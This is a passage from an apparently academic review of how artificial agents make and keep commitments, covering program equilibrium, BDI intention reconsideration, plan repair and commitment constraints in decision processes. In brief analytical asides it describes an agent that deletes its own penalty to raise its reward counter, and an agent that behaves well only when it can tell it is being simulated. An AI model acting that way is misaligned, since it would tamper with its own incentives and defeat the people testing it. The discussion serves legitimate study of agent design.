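One result settles what happens when DupocBot meets CupodBot, a question that Critch, Dennis and Russell had left open. DupocBot, a FairBot with a limit on proof length, defects unless it proves that its opponent cooperates. CupodBot cooperates unless it proves that its opponent defects. The proof system used here treats the symbols for the two actions symmetrically, so swapping them turns any proof into another of the same length. It also turns each program into the other. The two programs must therefore take opposite actions, and since no opponent can exploit DupocBot,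 it defects and CupodBot cooperates. By the same symmetry, since two DupocBots cooperate with each other, two CupodBots defect, although CupodBot looks more trusting.

The outcomes of some pairings are still unknown. One program in the study cooperates with everybody except CupodBot, but it does so because its search for a certain proof fails. DupocBot would cooperate with this program only if it could prove, within its own length limit, that an equally long search fails. Nobody knows whether a proof that short exists. Duclaux and colleagues assume in their main results that it doesn't, and report separately what changes if it does.

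They then ran experiments with eight programs and payoffs of 3, 2, 0 and −1. With full transparency, mutual defection was still an equilibrium, but so was full cooperation. Every fully cooperative equilibrium included DupocBot. In simulated populations where the more successful programs became more common, every run ended in full cooperation. About 96 per cent of runs did so under the opposite assumption about the unsettled pairings.

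Under partial transparency, cooperation became possible at a sharp threshold. The study measures transparency as the share of uncertainty about the opponent's identity that the signal removes. With signals based on behaviour and α at 0.8, every equilibrium was mutual defection at a transparency of 0.47. At 0.48, full cooperation became an equilibrium and every simulated population reached it. With α at 0.5, the threshold was 0.14, or 0.07 if the signals were based on similarity of code. Programs that required certainty needed full transparency.

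These figures come from a small library of programs, and the researchers have not proved that more transparency always sustains more cooperation. Under the opposite assumption about the unsettled pairings, cooperation still appeared at high transparency, but without a single threshold. The sharp jump also results partly from the design, because each program switches from defecting to cooperating at a fixed value of α. Agents that know fairly little about each other may still know enough to collude, and this more general finding seems more reliable.

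### What neural networks do not offer

The theorems require a program that another program can analyse. A neural network's behaviour depends on millions or billions of numerical weights. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) argues that feeding one network's weights into another takes too much computation to be practical and is poorly defined, since quite different weights can produce the same behaviour. Cooper and colleagues also warn that it may be difficult or impossible to prove anything about the output of a large network.

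Simulation looks more feasible, because anyone with a copy of a network can run it without understanding it. But the equilibrium argument holds only if the simulated opponent receives exactly the same input as the real one, and a deployed system has instructions, memory and tools that the other side may not be able to reproduce. If the system can tell a simulation from the real encounter, its good behaviour in the simulation is weak evidence of how it will behave in the real one.

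The code an agent shows must also be the code it will run. Barasz and colleagues call the perfectly reliable exchange of source code the most artificial part of their setting. The stranded agent could show the driver an honest program and run another one in town, or its operator could update it on the way. To rule this out, the driver would need secure hardware or a trusted third party, and so would again be relying on a commitment device.

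Most of these results also assume that everyone knows everyone's payoffs. *Commitment games with conditional information revelation* points out that private information can prevent cooperation even between transparent agents, and proposes that agents commit to revealing it under certain conditions. In the rescue, a driver who does not know that the ride is worth 1,000 to the agent may demand too much and lose the deal.

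Neural networks are opaque, so Lin and colleagues have language models write policies as ordinary code, which other language models can read and respond to. These readers may misinterpret the code, whereas FairBot relies on a proof. Whether an agent benefits from keeping a commitment then depends again on how accurately the other side reads the agent.

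## Simulations of planning agents that resist changing their plans

An agent may benefit from sticking to a plan even when nobody is trying to predict its actions, because working out the best move takes time and the world changes in the meantime. In *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987), Michael Bratman argued that people cope with this by making partial plans and rarely reconsidering them. Computer scientists expressed his theory in formal logic, then built agents based on it that they could test in simulated worlds.

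### Plans that save thought

On Bratman's account, an intention differs from a desire because it settles a question. Cariani, in *Intention Reconsideration in Artificial Agents*, gives the example of someone who has booked a trip to New York to see a musical. She no longer has to decide where to spend the weekend, but she still has to think about means, such as which train to take. She can ignore anything that conflicts with the trip and leave the details until later. If a favourite musician then announces a concert in Washington for the same weekend, she may reopen the question and may still decide on New York.

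Bratman thought that people usually reconsider their intentions, or don't, out of habit. In his view, sticking to an intention without reflection is rational if the habit behind it is a reasonable one to have, judged broadly by its consequences.

Bratman later worked with David Israel and Martha Pollack to outline an artificial agent, now known as IRMA, that stores beliefs, desires, intentions and a library of plans. When new options come up, a filter removes those that conflict with the agent's intentions, and the agent deliberates about the rest. A filter override runs a quick test on the removed options and sends promising ones back for deliberation. Cariani points out that this test must use fewer resources than deliberation, or the agent might as well deliberate about everything. The test must also be wrong sometimes, because a quick test that always predicted the result of deliberation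 would make deliberation unnecessary.

IRMA is an early belief-desire-intention agent. Rao and Georgeff (1995) describe such an agent's beliefs as representing what it knows, its desires what motivates it, and its intentions what it has decided. They proposed such agents for tasks like managing air traffic and telecommunications networks, where conventional software was expensive to build and hard to verify.

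### When an agent may drop a goal

Cohen and Levesque, in *Intention is choice with commitment* (1990), defined an agent's commitment by the conditions under which it can drop its goals. An agent has a persistent goal that p if it wants p to become true, believes p is not yet true, and will keep the goal until it believes either that p has come true or that p never will. In a weaker version, the agent may also drop the goal when it believes some other stated condition holds.

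Rao and Georgeff (1991), in *Modeling Rational Agents within a BDI-Architecture*, treated intentions as basic, where Cohen and Levesque had built them out of beliefs and goals. They represented the future as a tree of possible paths and described three strategies that differ only in when an intention ends. Write A for "on every path", E for "on at least one path" and ◇p for "p is true at some point". Each strategy then has the form

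INTEND(A◇p) → A[INTEND(A◇p) until X],

where X depends on the strategy:

- Blind commitment: BEL(p). The agent believes that it has succeeded.
- Single-minded commitment: BEL(p) or not BEL(E◇p). The agent believes that it has succeeded, or no longer believes that success is possible.
- Open-minded commitment: BEL(p) or not GOAL(E◇p). The agent believes that it has succeeded, or no longer has success as a goal.

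Suppose the stranded agent formed an intention in the desert to pay the driver and is now in town. The table shows what it does under each strategy.

| Situation in town | Blind | Single-minded | Open-minded |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent can pay and its goals have not changed | Pays | Pays | Pays |
| The agent resets its goals by payoff wherever its strategy allows | Pays | Pays | Leaves |
| The driver has vanished for good | Keeps looking | Gives up | Gives up |
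| The agent wrongly believes that its bank transfer went through | Stops | Stops | Stops |

The open-minded agent gives up on a vanished driver because Rao and Georgeff allow an agent to have only goals it believes it can achieve. For an agent whose beliefs are true, they equate Cohen and Levesque's persistent goal with single-minded commitment, and the weaker version with open-minded commitment. They also describe a mixed strategy in which an agent can change its ends but does not reconsider the means it has chosen.

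Under Rao and Georgeff's other axioms, an agent can intend only what it believes possible, and it must eventually drop every intention. If the driver has vanished, a blindly committed agent must therefore go on believing that it can pay the driver until it believes that it has. Real software might instead search for ever. The axioms describe how a well-behaved agent's attitudes fit together, but a programmer still has to make the agent behave that way.

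Rao and Georgeff acknowledge a related weakness. Their proof that a committed agent will eventually believe it has succeeded does not assume that the agent ever acts on its intentions. They therefore prove a further theorem about a single-minded agent that does only what it intends and keeps its beliefs about the goal as it acts. Such an agent knows that its success depends on continuing to act, so it avoids what planning researchers call the Little Nell problem, in which an agent plans to save Nell from an oncoming train, infers from its plan that she will be safe, and then drops the plan as unnecessary.

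If the driver can tell which strategy the agent follows, he will stop for a blind or single-minded agent that intends to pay, and the agent will get 900. But an agent following either strategy would also carry out a foolish intention, such as paying 1,200 for a ride worth 1,000, even though it would have been better off staying in the desert. Under Gauthier's revised test, the agent would not have to keep that promise.

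### Bold and cautious agents in Tileworld

Researchers needed a world in which they could control how quickly things changed to find out how much commitment is useful. *Introducing the Tileworld* (Pollack and Ringuette, 1990) describes one in which a simulated robot moves around a grid, avoiding obstacles and pushing tiles into holes. Each hole is worth a number of points, and new holes appear while the robot works. Pollack and Ringuette expected the best way of managing deliberation to depend largely on the environment.

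Their robot used a version of IRMA. In one form of deliberation, it rated each hole h by

score(h) / (distance from the robot to h + twice the total distance from h to the tiles it needs).

Suppose a hole worth 6 points is four steps away and needs one tile, which lies one step from the hole. Its rating is 6/(4 + 2) = 1. While the robot is on its way, a hole worth 9 points appears ten steps away, with the nearest tile four steps from it. That hole's rating is only 9/(10 + 8) = 0.5.

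Pollack and Ringuette's filter override compares only the holes' point values. The robot reconsiders if the new hole is worth over v points more than the current one, where the experimenter sets v. With v at 2, the new hole passes the test, so the robot deliberates, but it continues to the first hole. With v at 4, it would have continued without deliberating. A high v saves time here, but it would also make the robot overlook a hole worth 9 points right beside it.

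Kinny and Georgeff (1991), in *Commitment and Effectiveness of Situated Agents*, used a simplified Tileworld and varied how fast the world changed and how long planning took. Cautious agents reconsidered their plans at every clock tick, bold agents only after finishing their current plan, and others after a fixed number of ticks. Cariani reports that bold agents did better when the world changed slowly, because they did not waste time reconsidering, and that cautious agents did best when it changed very fast.

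Suppose a hole is ten steps away, and planning takes one tick, as does each step. A bold agent plans once and arrives after 11 ticks, while a cautious agent that plans before every step needs 20. If nothing changes on the way, the cautious agent has spent nine extra ticks confirming its plan. If the hole disappears after five ticks, the bold agent spends six more walking to an empty square, while the cautious agent finds out the next time it plans. If planning took no time, both would need ten ticks to reach a hole that stayed put, and the cautious agent could still turn back if the hole disappeared.

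These simulations support commitment as a way of saving time, and the amount it saves depends on how long planning takes. The simulated worlds are very simple. Cariani thinks many of the lessons still hold in more detailed models, but objects to reconsidering plans on a schedule, because reconsideration should depend on how the world or the agent has changed, and elapsed time is a poor guide to that.

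### Reconsidering when something stands out

Cariani rejects the alternative of reconsidering when a new option is much more desirable overall than the current plan, because working out overall desirability is what deliberation does. The test would therefore take about as much effort as the deliberation it was supposed to save.

Martijn Schut and colleagues used rougher estimates instead. Their Tileworld agent divides its average distance from the squares on the board by the number of holes that have appeared since it last deliberated. It keeps its plan if the result is greater than the number of steps to its intended hole, and otherwise it reconsiders. If the average distance is 8 and the intended hole is six steps away, the agent keeps its plan after one new hole (8/1 > 6) but reconsiders after two (8/2 < 6). Cariani objects that the calculation leaves out how much the new holes are worth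 and how close they are. Schut and colleagues present it as reasoning about whether to reason, but he thinks it is a simple check on the surroundings.

Cariani's own rule uses what he calls known determinants of desirability. These are features that affect how good an option is and that the agent knows at little or no cost, such as a hole's points or its distance. The agent reconsiders if, for at least one such feature i,

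dᵢ(alternative) − dᵢ(current plan) > τᵢ,

where dᵢ scores an option on that feature and τᵢ is the feature's own threshold. The comparison applies only between answers to the same question, so a plan about which hole to fill competes with other holes. Pollack and Ringuette's rule is the special case in which points are the only feature.

Suppose the robot is heading for a hole that is twelve steps away and worth 5 points, and its thresholds for reconsidering are 3 points for value and 6 steps for distance. A hole worth 9 points makes it reconsider wherever the hole appears, because it is worth 4 points more. A hole worth 2 points that is three steps away also makes it reconsider, because it is nine steps closer. A hole worth 7 points that is eleven steps away does not, because it is worth only 2 points more and is only one step closer. The robot ignores features that it would have to investigate,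 even if they turn out to matter.

This rule is more general than its predecessors and would be easy to add to an IRMA agent. But Cariani ran no simulations of it, and he says it urgently needs to be compared with the alternatives in Tileworld and elsewhere. A designer also has to choose the features and thresholds. For example, if an agent's overall aim is to reach a set number of points, progress towards that total may have to count as a separate feature.

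### Repair, replan or abandon

Once an agent decides that a plan needs attention, it can often fix part of it and keep the rest. Tewari (2026), in *When AI Agents Should Repair, Replan, or Abandon*, derives a rule for an agent that discovers its plan no longer works, perhaps because an airline has cancelled a flight or a software service refuses its requests. He measures the damage by d, the share of the remaining actions that the agent must recheck, including those that depend on the broken ones. The payoffs of its three options are

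repair: V − Δ(d) − c_R(d) − σ·δ_R(d)·n

replan: V − c_P − σ·δ_P·n

abandon: W.

V is the value of the best plan still available, and n is the number of actions left. Δ is how much worse the repaired plan is, c_R and c_P are the penalties for computation, and δ_R and δ_P measure how much of the plan each response changes. σ, which Tewari calls the stability price, is the penalty for changing an action that people or agents were relying on, for example because a supervisor had approved it.

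The cost of repair rises with the damage, while the cost of a new plan stays the same, so the agent should repair below some threshold of damage and replan above it. If a new plan is worth less than W, the agent should repair the old one as long as repair is worth more than W, and otherwise abandon the goal. With Tewari's baseline figures (V = 40, n = 30, c_P = 3, δ_P = 0.8, c_R = 6d^1.2, Δ = 8d^1.5 and δ_R = 0.25d), and assuming W is low enough to rule out giving up, the threshold is about 32 per cent damage when σ is 0 and about 65 per cent when σ is 0.25. Once σ reaches about 0.67, the agent should repair the plan however bad the damage is.

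The damage from one failure depends on how many other actions rely on the one that fails. In a plan of ten independent actions, a failure affects only one action. If each action depends on the one before, a random failure affects 5.5 actions on average. If the ten actions form two separate chains of five, the average is three. An agent that can arrange its work in parallel therefore has to abandon its plans less often.

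When disruptions keep coming, Tewari finds that an agent should sometimes continue with a plan it would never choose if it were starting from scratch, because every revision reduces its payoff. He also assumes that repairs make a plan harder to work with, so after enough repairs the agent does better to start again. Measuring the damage is worthwhile only if the result could change the agent's response. Suppose repair would be better than replanning by 4 if the damage is shallow and worse by 6 if it is deep, and both are equally likely. Without checking, the agent should replan. Checking lets it gain 4 half the time, an average gain of 2, so it should check only if doing so reduces its payoff by no more than 2.

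Tewari tested the static part of the theory with a separate program on 3,946 randomly generated cases and found no violations. This is good evidence that the algebra is right, but he ran no experiments with deployed agents. He compares the theory with earlier experiments, including a 2026 benchmark by Yuan and colleagues in which travel-planning agents faced disruptions. Repairing an itinerary preserved 86 to 92 per cent of it, compared with 57 to 65 per cent for replanning. Replanning did better only when several disruptions happened at once and the strongest model made the new plan. These results agree with the theory's general pattern, though Tewari did not fit any of its parameters to the data.

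In Tewari's model, if making new plans takes no resources and σ is 0, the best policy is to replan at every disturbance. Once planning takes no resources, the only reason to prefer an old plan to a better new one is that someone else is relying on it. Tewari expects language models to push agents toward this policy by reducing the resources planning takes, and he recommends penalizing an agent for each change it makes when others depend on its plans.

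### An objection from reinforcement learning

All this work is based on Bratman's picture of an agent that first settles on an end and then looks for means. *Plans, Planning, and Intention*, a 2026 conference abstract, argues that reinforcement learning explains planning better. In reinforcement learning, an agent acts, compares the outcome with what it expected, and adjusts the value it gives to that action. In the model-based form, it also learns how likely each action is to lead from one state to another. It can then plan by simulating sequences of actions and calculating their expected outcomes.

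Bratman holds that forming an intention ends deliberation about what to do and starts a search for means. According to the abstract, simulation combines deliberation with the search for means, because the agent works out the value of an end by simulating the steps that lead to it. As evidence, the abstract cites experiments in which people make a choice that affects which options they get next. Their first choices reflect both how likely the second options are and what they are worth, as expected if people simulate ahead.

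That evidence shows that people look ahead before choosing, but not that they look ahead again at every later step. Bratman's case for commitment concerns what happens after the choice. *Memory, Reinforcement Learning, and Temporally Extended Agency*, a second abstract from the same conference, argues that current reinforcement-learning models fail on this point. In these models, every decision is a choice about what to do now, and memory supplies information about the world. People also seem to remember what they intend to do and to stick to it when their motivation fluctuates. In navigation games, they often keep heading for a goal even after a disruption has made another goal better.

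The second abstract's main example is an unpleasant task that someone must do by Friday and can put off every day from Monday to Thursday, with a growing risk that something will get in the way. People can plan to do it early in the week and then do it. The abstract finds three explanations that a defender of reinforcement learning could give unsatisfactory: the task was not really unpleasant for them, they adopted a higher-level policy because of the risk, or they learned to treat a sequence of actions as a single unit.

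How much this matters for an artificial agent depends on its preferences. Suppose the finished task will be worth 100 after Friday, doing it has a payoff of −10 that day, and each day of delay carries a 2 per cent risk of losing the chance to do it. An agent with steady preferences needs no commitment. Acting on Monday is worth 90 and waiting a day is worth 0.98 × 90 = 88.2, so it acts on Monday. But if the agent counts everything after today at half its value, as Strotz's agent does, acting today is worth 50 − 10 = 40 and waiting a day is worth 0.98 × (50 − 5) = 44.1. It will put the task off until Friday, although on Sunday it would have preferred to do it on Monday. An intention that resists reconsideration or a change in how it discounts would help the second agent.

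### Persistence with known payoffs

Most of these reasons to stick with a plan disappear if deliberation takes no time or effort and the agent knows every payoff. Pollack and Ringuette noted that an agent may not need a separate filter if deliberation is very simple. If an agent's preferences don't change and nobody responds to forecasts of its behaviour, then by Bellman's principle, reconsidering an optimal plan just confirms it.

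In the rescue, reconsidering leads the agent to abandon its plan, so an agent that sticks to plans only to save effort has no reason to pay. Once in town, it would benefit from working everything out again as long as the effort reduced its payoff by less than 100, the amount it saves by leaving without paying.

Cariani's rule would make the agent pay as long as the driver's price did not exceed its threshold for money, so it fails at higher prices, just as a fixed bonus for keeping resolutions does. Cariani offers the threshold as a way to avoid the effort of deliberating, so an agent that could deliberate effortlessly would have no use for it.

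Tewari's model does not fit the rescue unmodified, because he assumes that an undamaged plan is as good as the best new one. When the agent reaches town, its plan to pay is undamaged but worth 100 less than leaving. If planning is free, the agent will keep to its plan only if the stability price of switching is at least 100. Tewari means that price to reflect the loss a change causes when others rely on the plan. The driver does rely on the agent's plan, but once he has given the lift, his loss does not reduce the agent's payoff unless the agent's designer has made it count.

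A habit of never reopening a promise would have excellent consequences for an agent that meets drivers who can detect it. This benefit does not depend on limited time, since an agent that could think infinitely fast would gain it too. Defending the habit this way is closer to Gauthier's argument for being someone others can trust. Bratman does not extend his appeal to good habits that far, and his no-regret condition lets the agent keep the money.

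*Using Sub-Optimal Plan Detection to Identify Commitment Abandonment in Discrete Environments* (Pereira, Oren and Meneguzzi, 2020) describes a program that monitors an agent's actions and flags a commitment as abandoned when too many of them fail to bring the promised goal closer. It was correct in nearly all the test cases. A customer could use such a program to notice that a courier's truck was heading the wrong way and replace the courier. It would not help the driver in the desert, because the agent has not yet done anything to monitor when the driver must decide whether to stop.

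## Commitments built in as penalties, constraints or contracts

An agent's designer can act before the agent meets the driver in the desert, whereas a monitor that flags broken promises acts too late to help the driver. The agent can still choose whatever has the highest payoff, while the designer changes the options it chooses from. In *Designing Preferences, Beliefs, and Identities for Artificial Intelligence*, Conitzer (2019) notes that economists usually take an agent's preferences as given, but that someone has to specify an artificial agent's preferences. He adds that the algorithm's designer has a strong form of commitment power "and might as well use it".

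### Four ways to make the agent pay

The simplest way is to remove the option of refusing to pay. The designer programs the agent so that, after a lift, paying is the only action available to it in town. The agent still takes its best available action, which is now worth 900, and a driver who knows how the agent chooses will stop for it.

The designer could instead leave both actions in place and subtract 150 from the agent's payoff if it leaves the driver unpaid. Refusing to pay is then worth 850 and paying is worth 900, so the agent pays. Any penalty above 100 has this effect, but a very large one can deter the agent from accepting the lift if payments sometimes fail. Suppose that one payment in a hundred fails for reasons outside the agent's control. With a penalty of 150, accepting a lift is worth 0.99 × 900 + 0.01 × 850 = 899.5. With a penalty of a million, it is worth about −9,100,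 so an agent that is free to decline the lift will stay in the desert.

A constraint on policies lets the agent follow any policy that pays the driver. The agent might pay in cash or by bank transfer, on arrival or an hour later, whichever suits it best. In the rescue, this has the same result as removing an option, but it is more useful when there are many ways to keep a promise.

In an escrow arrangement, the agent hands the 100 it will owe to an outside party before the ride, and that party passes it to the driver once the driver proves that the agent has arrived. This leaves the agent nothing to decide in town, unlike a deposit, which it could still choose to forfeit by refusing to pay. The outside party must be someone the agent can reach from the desert and the driver trusts.

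| Method | What the agent must remember | Who can undo it | If paying turns out to cost the agent 200, not 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removed option | That it took a lift | Anyone who can restore the option | It pays and gets 800 |
| Penalty of 150 | That it took a lift and has not paid | Anyone who can edit its payoffs | It refuses, because 850 is more than 800 |
| Policy constraint | Its policy, or how much of the promise it still has to keep | Anyone who can drop the constraint and plan again | It pays and gets 800 |
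| Escrow | Nothing, because the holder keeps the record | The holder, unless the driver must consent | The holder pays and the agent gets 800 |

None of these methods protects the agent from overestimating the value of the ride. If being in town turns out to be worth only 50, the driver still gets his 100 in all four cases, and the agent ends up 50 worse off than if it had stayed in the desert.

The agent may be able to undo some of these arrangements itself. Removing an option or imposing a constraint doesn't change its payoffs, so in town it would still gain 100 by restoring the option or dropping the constraint. A penalty does change what the agent wants. If the agent judges the future by its present payoffs, which include the penalty, then deleting the penalty and refusing is still worth only 850, so it has no reason to delete it. An agent that only wants a high number on its reward counter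 would delete the penalty.

Conitzer points out that designers also decide where one agent ends and another begins. For example, if a self-driving car's software is updated together with that of every other car of the same make, using data that those cars recorded, it is unclear whether the car has an agent of its own. Designers can also decide what an agent remembers, which would usually be impossible or wrong to do to a person. Conitzer suggests that if a car's memory is erased when it starts serving a new user, we may think of the result as a different agent. These details matter to the driver in the desert, because a penalty for leaving him unpaid does nothing if the agent forgets the lift, and the stranded agent's promise is of little use if a separate program controls its bank account.

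A designer who builds in particular commitments can also leave others out. Conitzer objects to functional decision theory because of a case in which a perfect predictor gives you $100 if it expects that you would otherwise cause a disaster for everyone, equivalent to losing $1,000. He says the theory tells you to cause the disaster even if you first hear of the game after the predictor has decided not to pay, which he finds unacceptable. An agent with a built-in commitment to pay drivers avoids this problem, but its designer has to foresee which promises it will need to make.

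### A commitment as a constraint on a policy

A Markov decision process is a standard model of an agent that acts step by step in a world with chance events. It specifies:

- a set of states s, including a starting state
- a set of actions a
- the probability P(s′ | s, a) that taking action a in state s leads to state s′
- the reward R(s, a) for taking action a in state s
- the number of steps.

The next state depends only on the present state and action, so earlier events matter only if the present state records them. A policy π gives the probability π(a | s) of taking action a in state s.

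In this model, a commitment is a promise that a certain condition will hold by time T with probability at least p. Zhang, Durfee and Singh (2023), in *Risk-aware analysis for interpretations of probabilistic achievement and maintenance commitments*, add it as one more line to a linear program, a kind of optimisation problem that computers solve efficiently. Let x(s, a) be the probability that the agent reaches state s and takes action a there. Each state includes the time, so the agent can visit it only once. The agent then maximises

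Σ x(s, a) R(s, a)

subject to

- x(s, a) ≥ 0 for every s and a
- Σₐ x(s′, a) = Σ x(s, a) P(s′ | s, a) for every s′ except the starting state, where the left side equals 1
- Σ x(s, a) ≥ p, summed over the states at time T in which the promised condition holds.

The first two conditions make the probabilities consistent with one another, and the last is the commitment. Dividing x(s, a) by the total probability of reaching s gives the policy.

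Suppose the rescued agent is in town and has promised to pay with probability p. It maximises 900x(pay) + 1,000x(refuse), where x(pay) and x(refuse) are the probabilities of paying and refusing and add up to 1. The promise requires x(pay) to be at least p. The best solution is to pay with probability exactly p, which is worth 1,000 − 100p, or 900 if p is 1.

The driver's forecast does not fit into the process, because P depends on what the agent does and the forecast depends on what the agent would do. The designer can handle this by finding the best policy for each possible p, then working out the driver's response to it. The ride costs him 40, as before, so he stops whenever p is above 0.4.

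Durfee and Singh (2015), in *Commitment Semantics for Sequential Decision Making Under Reward Uncertainty*, choose among commitments in much the same way. For each promise, they add the agent's best payoff to the promise's value to the other party, and cooperating agents pick the promise with the highest total. In the rescue, that total is 960 for every p above 0.4, because paying only moves 100 from one party to the other. The two parties would have to settle p in some other way.

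### Answering for the policy instead of the outcome

Suppose a robot can open a gate for a person using a switch that works 70 per cent of the time. It cannot honestly promise that the gate will open. Durfee and Singh argue that an agent should answer only for its own actions, because those are what it controls. On their account, an agent keeps a commitment if it follows a policy that, when it made the promise, had at least the promised probability of achieving the promised condition.

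With time for two tries, the robot can promise to open the gate with probability 1 − 0.3² = 0.91. This commits it to a policy that gives that probability, so it keeps the commitment even if both tries fail, and breaks it if its policy is to try only once, even if the gate opens.

This seems a fair standard for the robot, but the person at the gate can't easily apply it, because a shut gate looks the same whether the robot had bad luck or made too little effort. The standard therefore works best when someone can inspect the robot's program or observe it many times.

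An agent that replans along the way also needs to know what its commitment still requires. After one failed try, the robot can open the gate with probability 0.7 at most, so no new plan can achieve the promised 0.91 from there. But the promise would mean nothing if the robot could lower it to whatever was convenient. In *Minimizing Maximum Regret in Commitment Constrained Sequential Decision Making*, Zhang, Singh and Durfee (2017) have the agent calculate the probability that its old plan would still achieve from the present state, and require any new plan to at least match it. Here that probability is 0.7, which keeps the original promise because 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.91.

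A promise to keep things as they are is harder to rely on than a promise to change them. If the robot promises that a shut door will be open by noon with probability 0.8, the person can plan as if it will not open any earlier, and Zhang and colleagues prove a limit on how much the person can lose by being this cautious. If the door is already open and the robot promises to leave it open until noon with probability 0.8, the person doesn't know whether, in the remaining cases, it will close at once, just before noon or sometime in between. The 2023 paper proves that no way of interpreting such a promise limits the possible loss, and it suggests that the promise should include more detail. Schelling's prisoner has to make this harder kind of promise, because he would have to keep quiet for years after his release, whereas a promise to pay a driver is a promise of change.

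### What changes when rewards are uncertain

The 2017 paper includes a small example called Twin-States. An agent starts in state A and promises to be in A at the end. At each step it has three options:

- move between A and B, for a reward of 0
- take a familiar action, which is worth 2 in A and 3 in B
- take an untested action, which is worth 1, 3 or 5 in A and 0, 2 or 4 in B.

The agent learns what the untested action is worth in a state only by trying it there.

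Suppose there are 13 steps, and the untested action is worth 1 in A and 0 in B. An agent that knows this only needs to compare two plans. Staying in A and taking the familiar action every time is worth 13 × 2 = 26. Moving to B, taking the familiar action 11 times and moving back is worth 11 × 3 = 33. An agent that has to find out might try the untested action in A for 1, move to B, try it there for 0, take the familiar action nine times for 27 and move back, for a total of 28.

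The best methods that Zhang and colleagues tested risk at most that same loss of 5 over 13 steps, whatever the rewards turn out to be. An agent that picks each action to limit its immediate loss could miss out on 21, and one that follows a policy designed for a single guess at the rewards could miss out on 31.

The agent can easily keep its promise, since it is never more than one step from A. Deciding what to do in the meantime is hard, because a good policy has to cover everything the agent might learn, and the number of possible histories grows very quickly. If the rewards are known, the problem reduces to the single linear program above. Durfee and Singh describe such an agent as choosing one policy at the outset and following it "unswervingly".

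An agent that is uncertain about its rewards can always keep its promise by following its first plan and ignoring what it learns. Uncertainty about what its actions will do is more serious, because the agent may discover that its plan was never likely to work. In 2015, Durfee and Singh regarded what the agent owes in that case as an open problem.

An agent that knows how likely each possible reward is can plan for what it will learn about its rewards as it would for any other chance event. Zhang, Durfee and colleagues, in *Commitment Semantics for Sequential Decision Making under Reward Uncertainty*, give the example of a seller who has promised to supply a buyer and may later get a more lucrative order. If the seller plans in advance for every such order, they argue, it never has an incentive to change its policy. This is true only when the alternatives are other policies that keep the promise.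 The seller might still gain by abandoning the buyer when the lucrative order arrives, so something still has to enforce the promise.

### Exceptions written in advance

Most promises have exceptions, and a badly chosen exception can make a promise worthless. Durfee and Singh give the example of a commitment that holds only if no better goal arises in the meantime. In the rescue, keeping the money is always better once the agent is in town, so this exception would always release the agent from paying.

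An exception tied to a chance event can benefit both sides. Suppose that one time in ten the agent arrives with a fault that it must pay to repair immediately, so that paying the driver lowers its payoff by 700 instead of 100. If the agent must pay the driver regardless, its expected payoff is 0.9 × 900 + 0.1 × 300 = 840. If the agreement excuses it when it has the fault, its expected payoff is 0.9 × 900 + 0.1 × 1,000 = 910. The driver's expected profit falls from 60 to 50, so he still stops. They could also raise the price to 112, which would give the agent about 899 and the driver about 61, both more than without the exception.

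When all payoffs are known, the driver and the agent can work this out before the ride. But the driver must be able to check whether the agent really has the fault, and the agent must not be able to cause it. Otherwise the agent could claim the exception every time.

When only the agent can detect the fault, a fee for leaving the agreement can replace an inspection. Durfee and Singh describe contracts, devised by Sandholm and Lesser, that let an agent drop a commitment by paying a set penalty. Suppose the fee is 300, payable to the driver after the repair, and a court will enforce it. Without the fault, the agent pays the 100 it owes. With the fault, it leaves, because it would rather lose 300 than 700. On average the agent gets 0.9 × 900 + 0.1 × 700 = 880, and the driver makes 0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × 300 − 40 = 80. Both do better than if the agent always had to pay what it owed.

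According to Durfee and Singh, the weakness of such fees is that the other party usually can't tell how likely the agent is to leave, because it doesn't know the agent's goals or chances of success. But if both sides know all the payoffs and probabilities, the driver can work out that the agent will leave one time in ten.

A promised probability below 1 can also leave room for exceptions. In another version of the gate example, the switch always works, but half the time a crowd makes it hard to reach. The robot finds out early whether there is a crowd. Opening the gate is worth 1.01 to the robot without a crowd and −5.01 with one, while avoiding the crowd is worth −0.81. An open gate is worth 3 to the person. If the robot always opens the gate, it gets −2 on average, and the joint total is 1. If it promises a probability of only 0.5 and opens the gate when there is no crowd, it gets 0.1 on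 average. The joint total is then 1.6, if a 0.5 chance of an open gate is worth half as much to the person as a certain one.

In their 2023 paper, Zhang and colleagues recommend a single probability like this because listing every exception would take too much effort and the other party could rarely observe the exceptions anyway. When all payoffs are known, it is easy to see which exceptions are worth having, but checking whether they have occurred may still be just as difficult.

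### Agents that learn to make agreements

Agents can make some commitments themselves instead of relying on designers to write them all. Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell (2022) studied reinforcement learners that can agree to binding transfers of reward. Consider a prisoner's dilemma in which each player gets −1 if both cooperate and −2 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 0 and a lone cooperator gets −3. A player always gains 1 by defecting. If both sign a contract that makes any defector give the other player 1.5, each does better by cooperating, whatever the other does.

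In *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025), Zhu, Subramanian and colleagues object that changing agents' rewards may not be feasible in practice. In their alternative, each agent announces what it intends to do, sees what the others have announced, and accepts or rejects the joint plan. The environment enforces the plan if every agent accepts it; otherwise, they all choose freely. These commitments are conditional, like those in the commitment folk theorem, but the agents need to see only each other's proposed actions, not each other's programs.

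Each agent learns what to propose, what to accept, and what to do without an agreement in order to increase its own long-term reward. This learning accounts for how its proposals affect the others' willingness to accept. In some versions, training also discourages proposals that would leave any agent worse off than no agreement would.

In the prisoner's dilemma above, with results averaged over 10 random seeds, the agents learned to propose and accept mutual cooperation. Without an agreement, their probability of cooperating fell to 0. Agents trained independently ended up defecting, and so did agents using the 2022 method of reward transfers. Zhu and colleagues attribute the transfer method's failure to the available contracts, which nobody had tailored to the game. This comparison, run by the developers of a rival method, therefore gives little evidence of how well suitable contracts would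 work.

A second game shows why the length of an agreement matters. In each round, a player can make a sacrifice that loses it 1 and gives the other player 2. If both players or neither make the sacrifice, both get 0. No agreement about a single round benefits both players. When Zhu and colleagues let agents commit to several rounds at once, the agents learned to take turns, which over 16 rounds is worth 8 to each of them before discounting. The rescue similarly needs an agreement that covers both steps, because the driver has to lose 40 before the agent pays him anything.

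The method also worked with more players. In a game where agents could contribute to a common fund or rely on others' contributions, groups of up to ten accepted joint plans more than 99 per cent of the time. However, the agents learned to make agreements that the environment then enforced. An agent trained this way would not pay the driver if nothing enforced the deal.

### When a robot would bind itself to people

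Jobst Heitzig and Ram Potham study a robot that might choose to make commitments because of its overall aim, which is to preserve and increase people's power. Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, measure a person's power by the range of goals that the person could achieve. If V(g) is the probability of achieving goal g, their preferred measure is

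power = log₂ Σ V(g)²,

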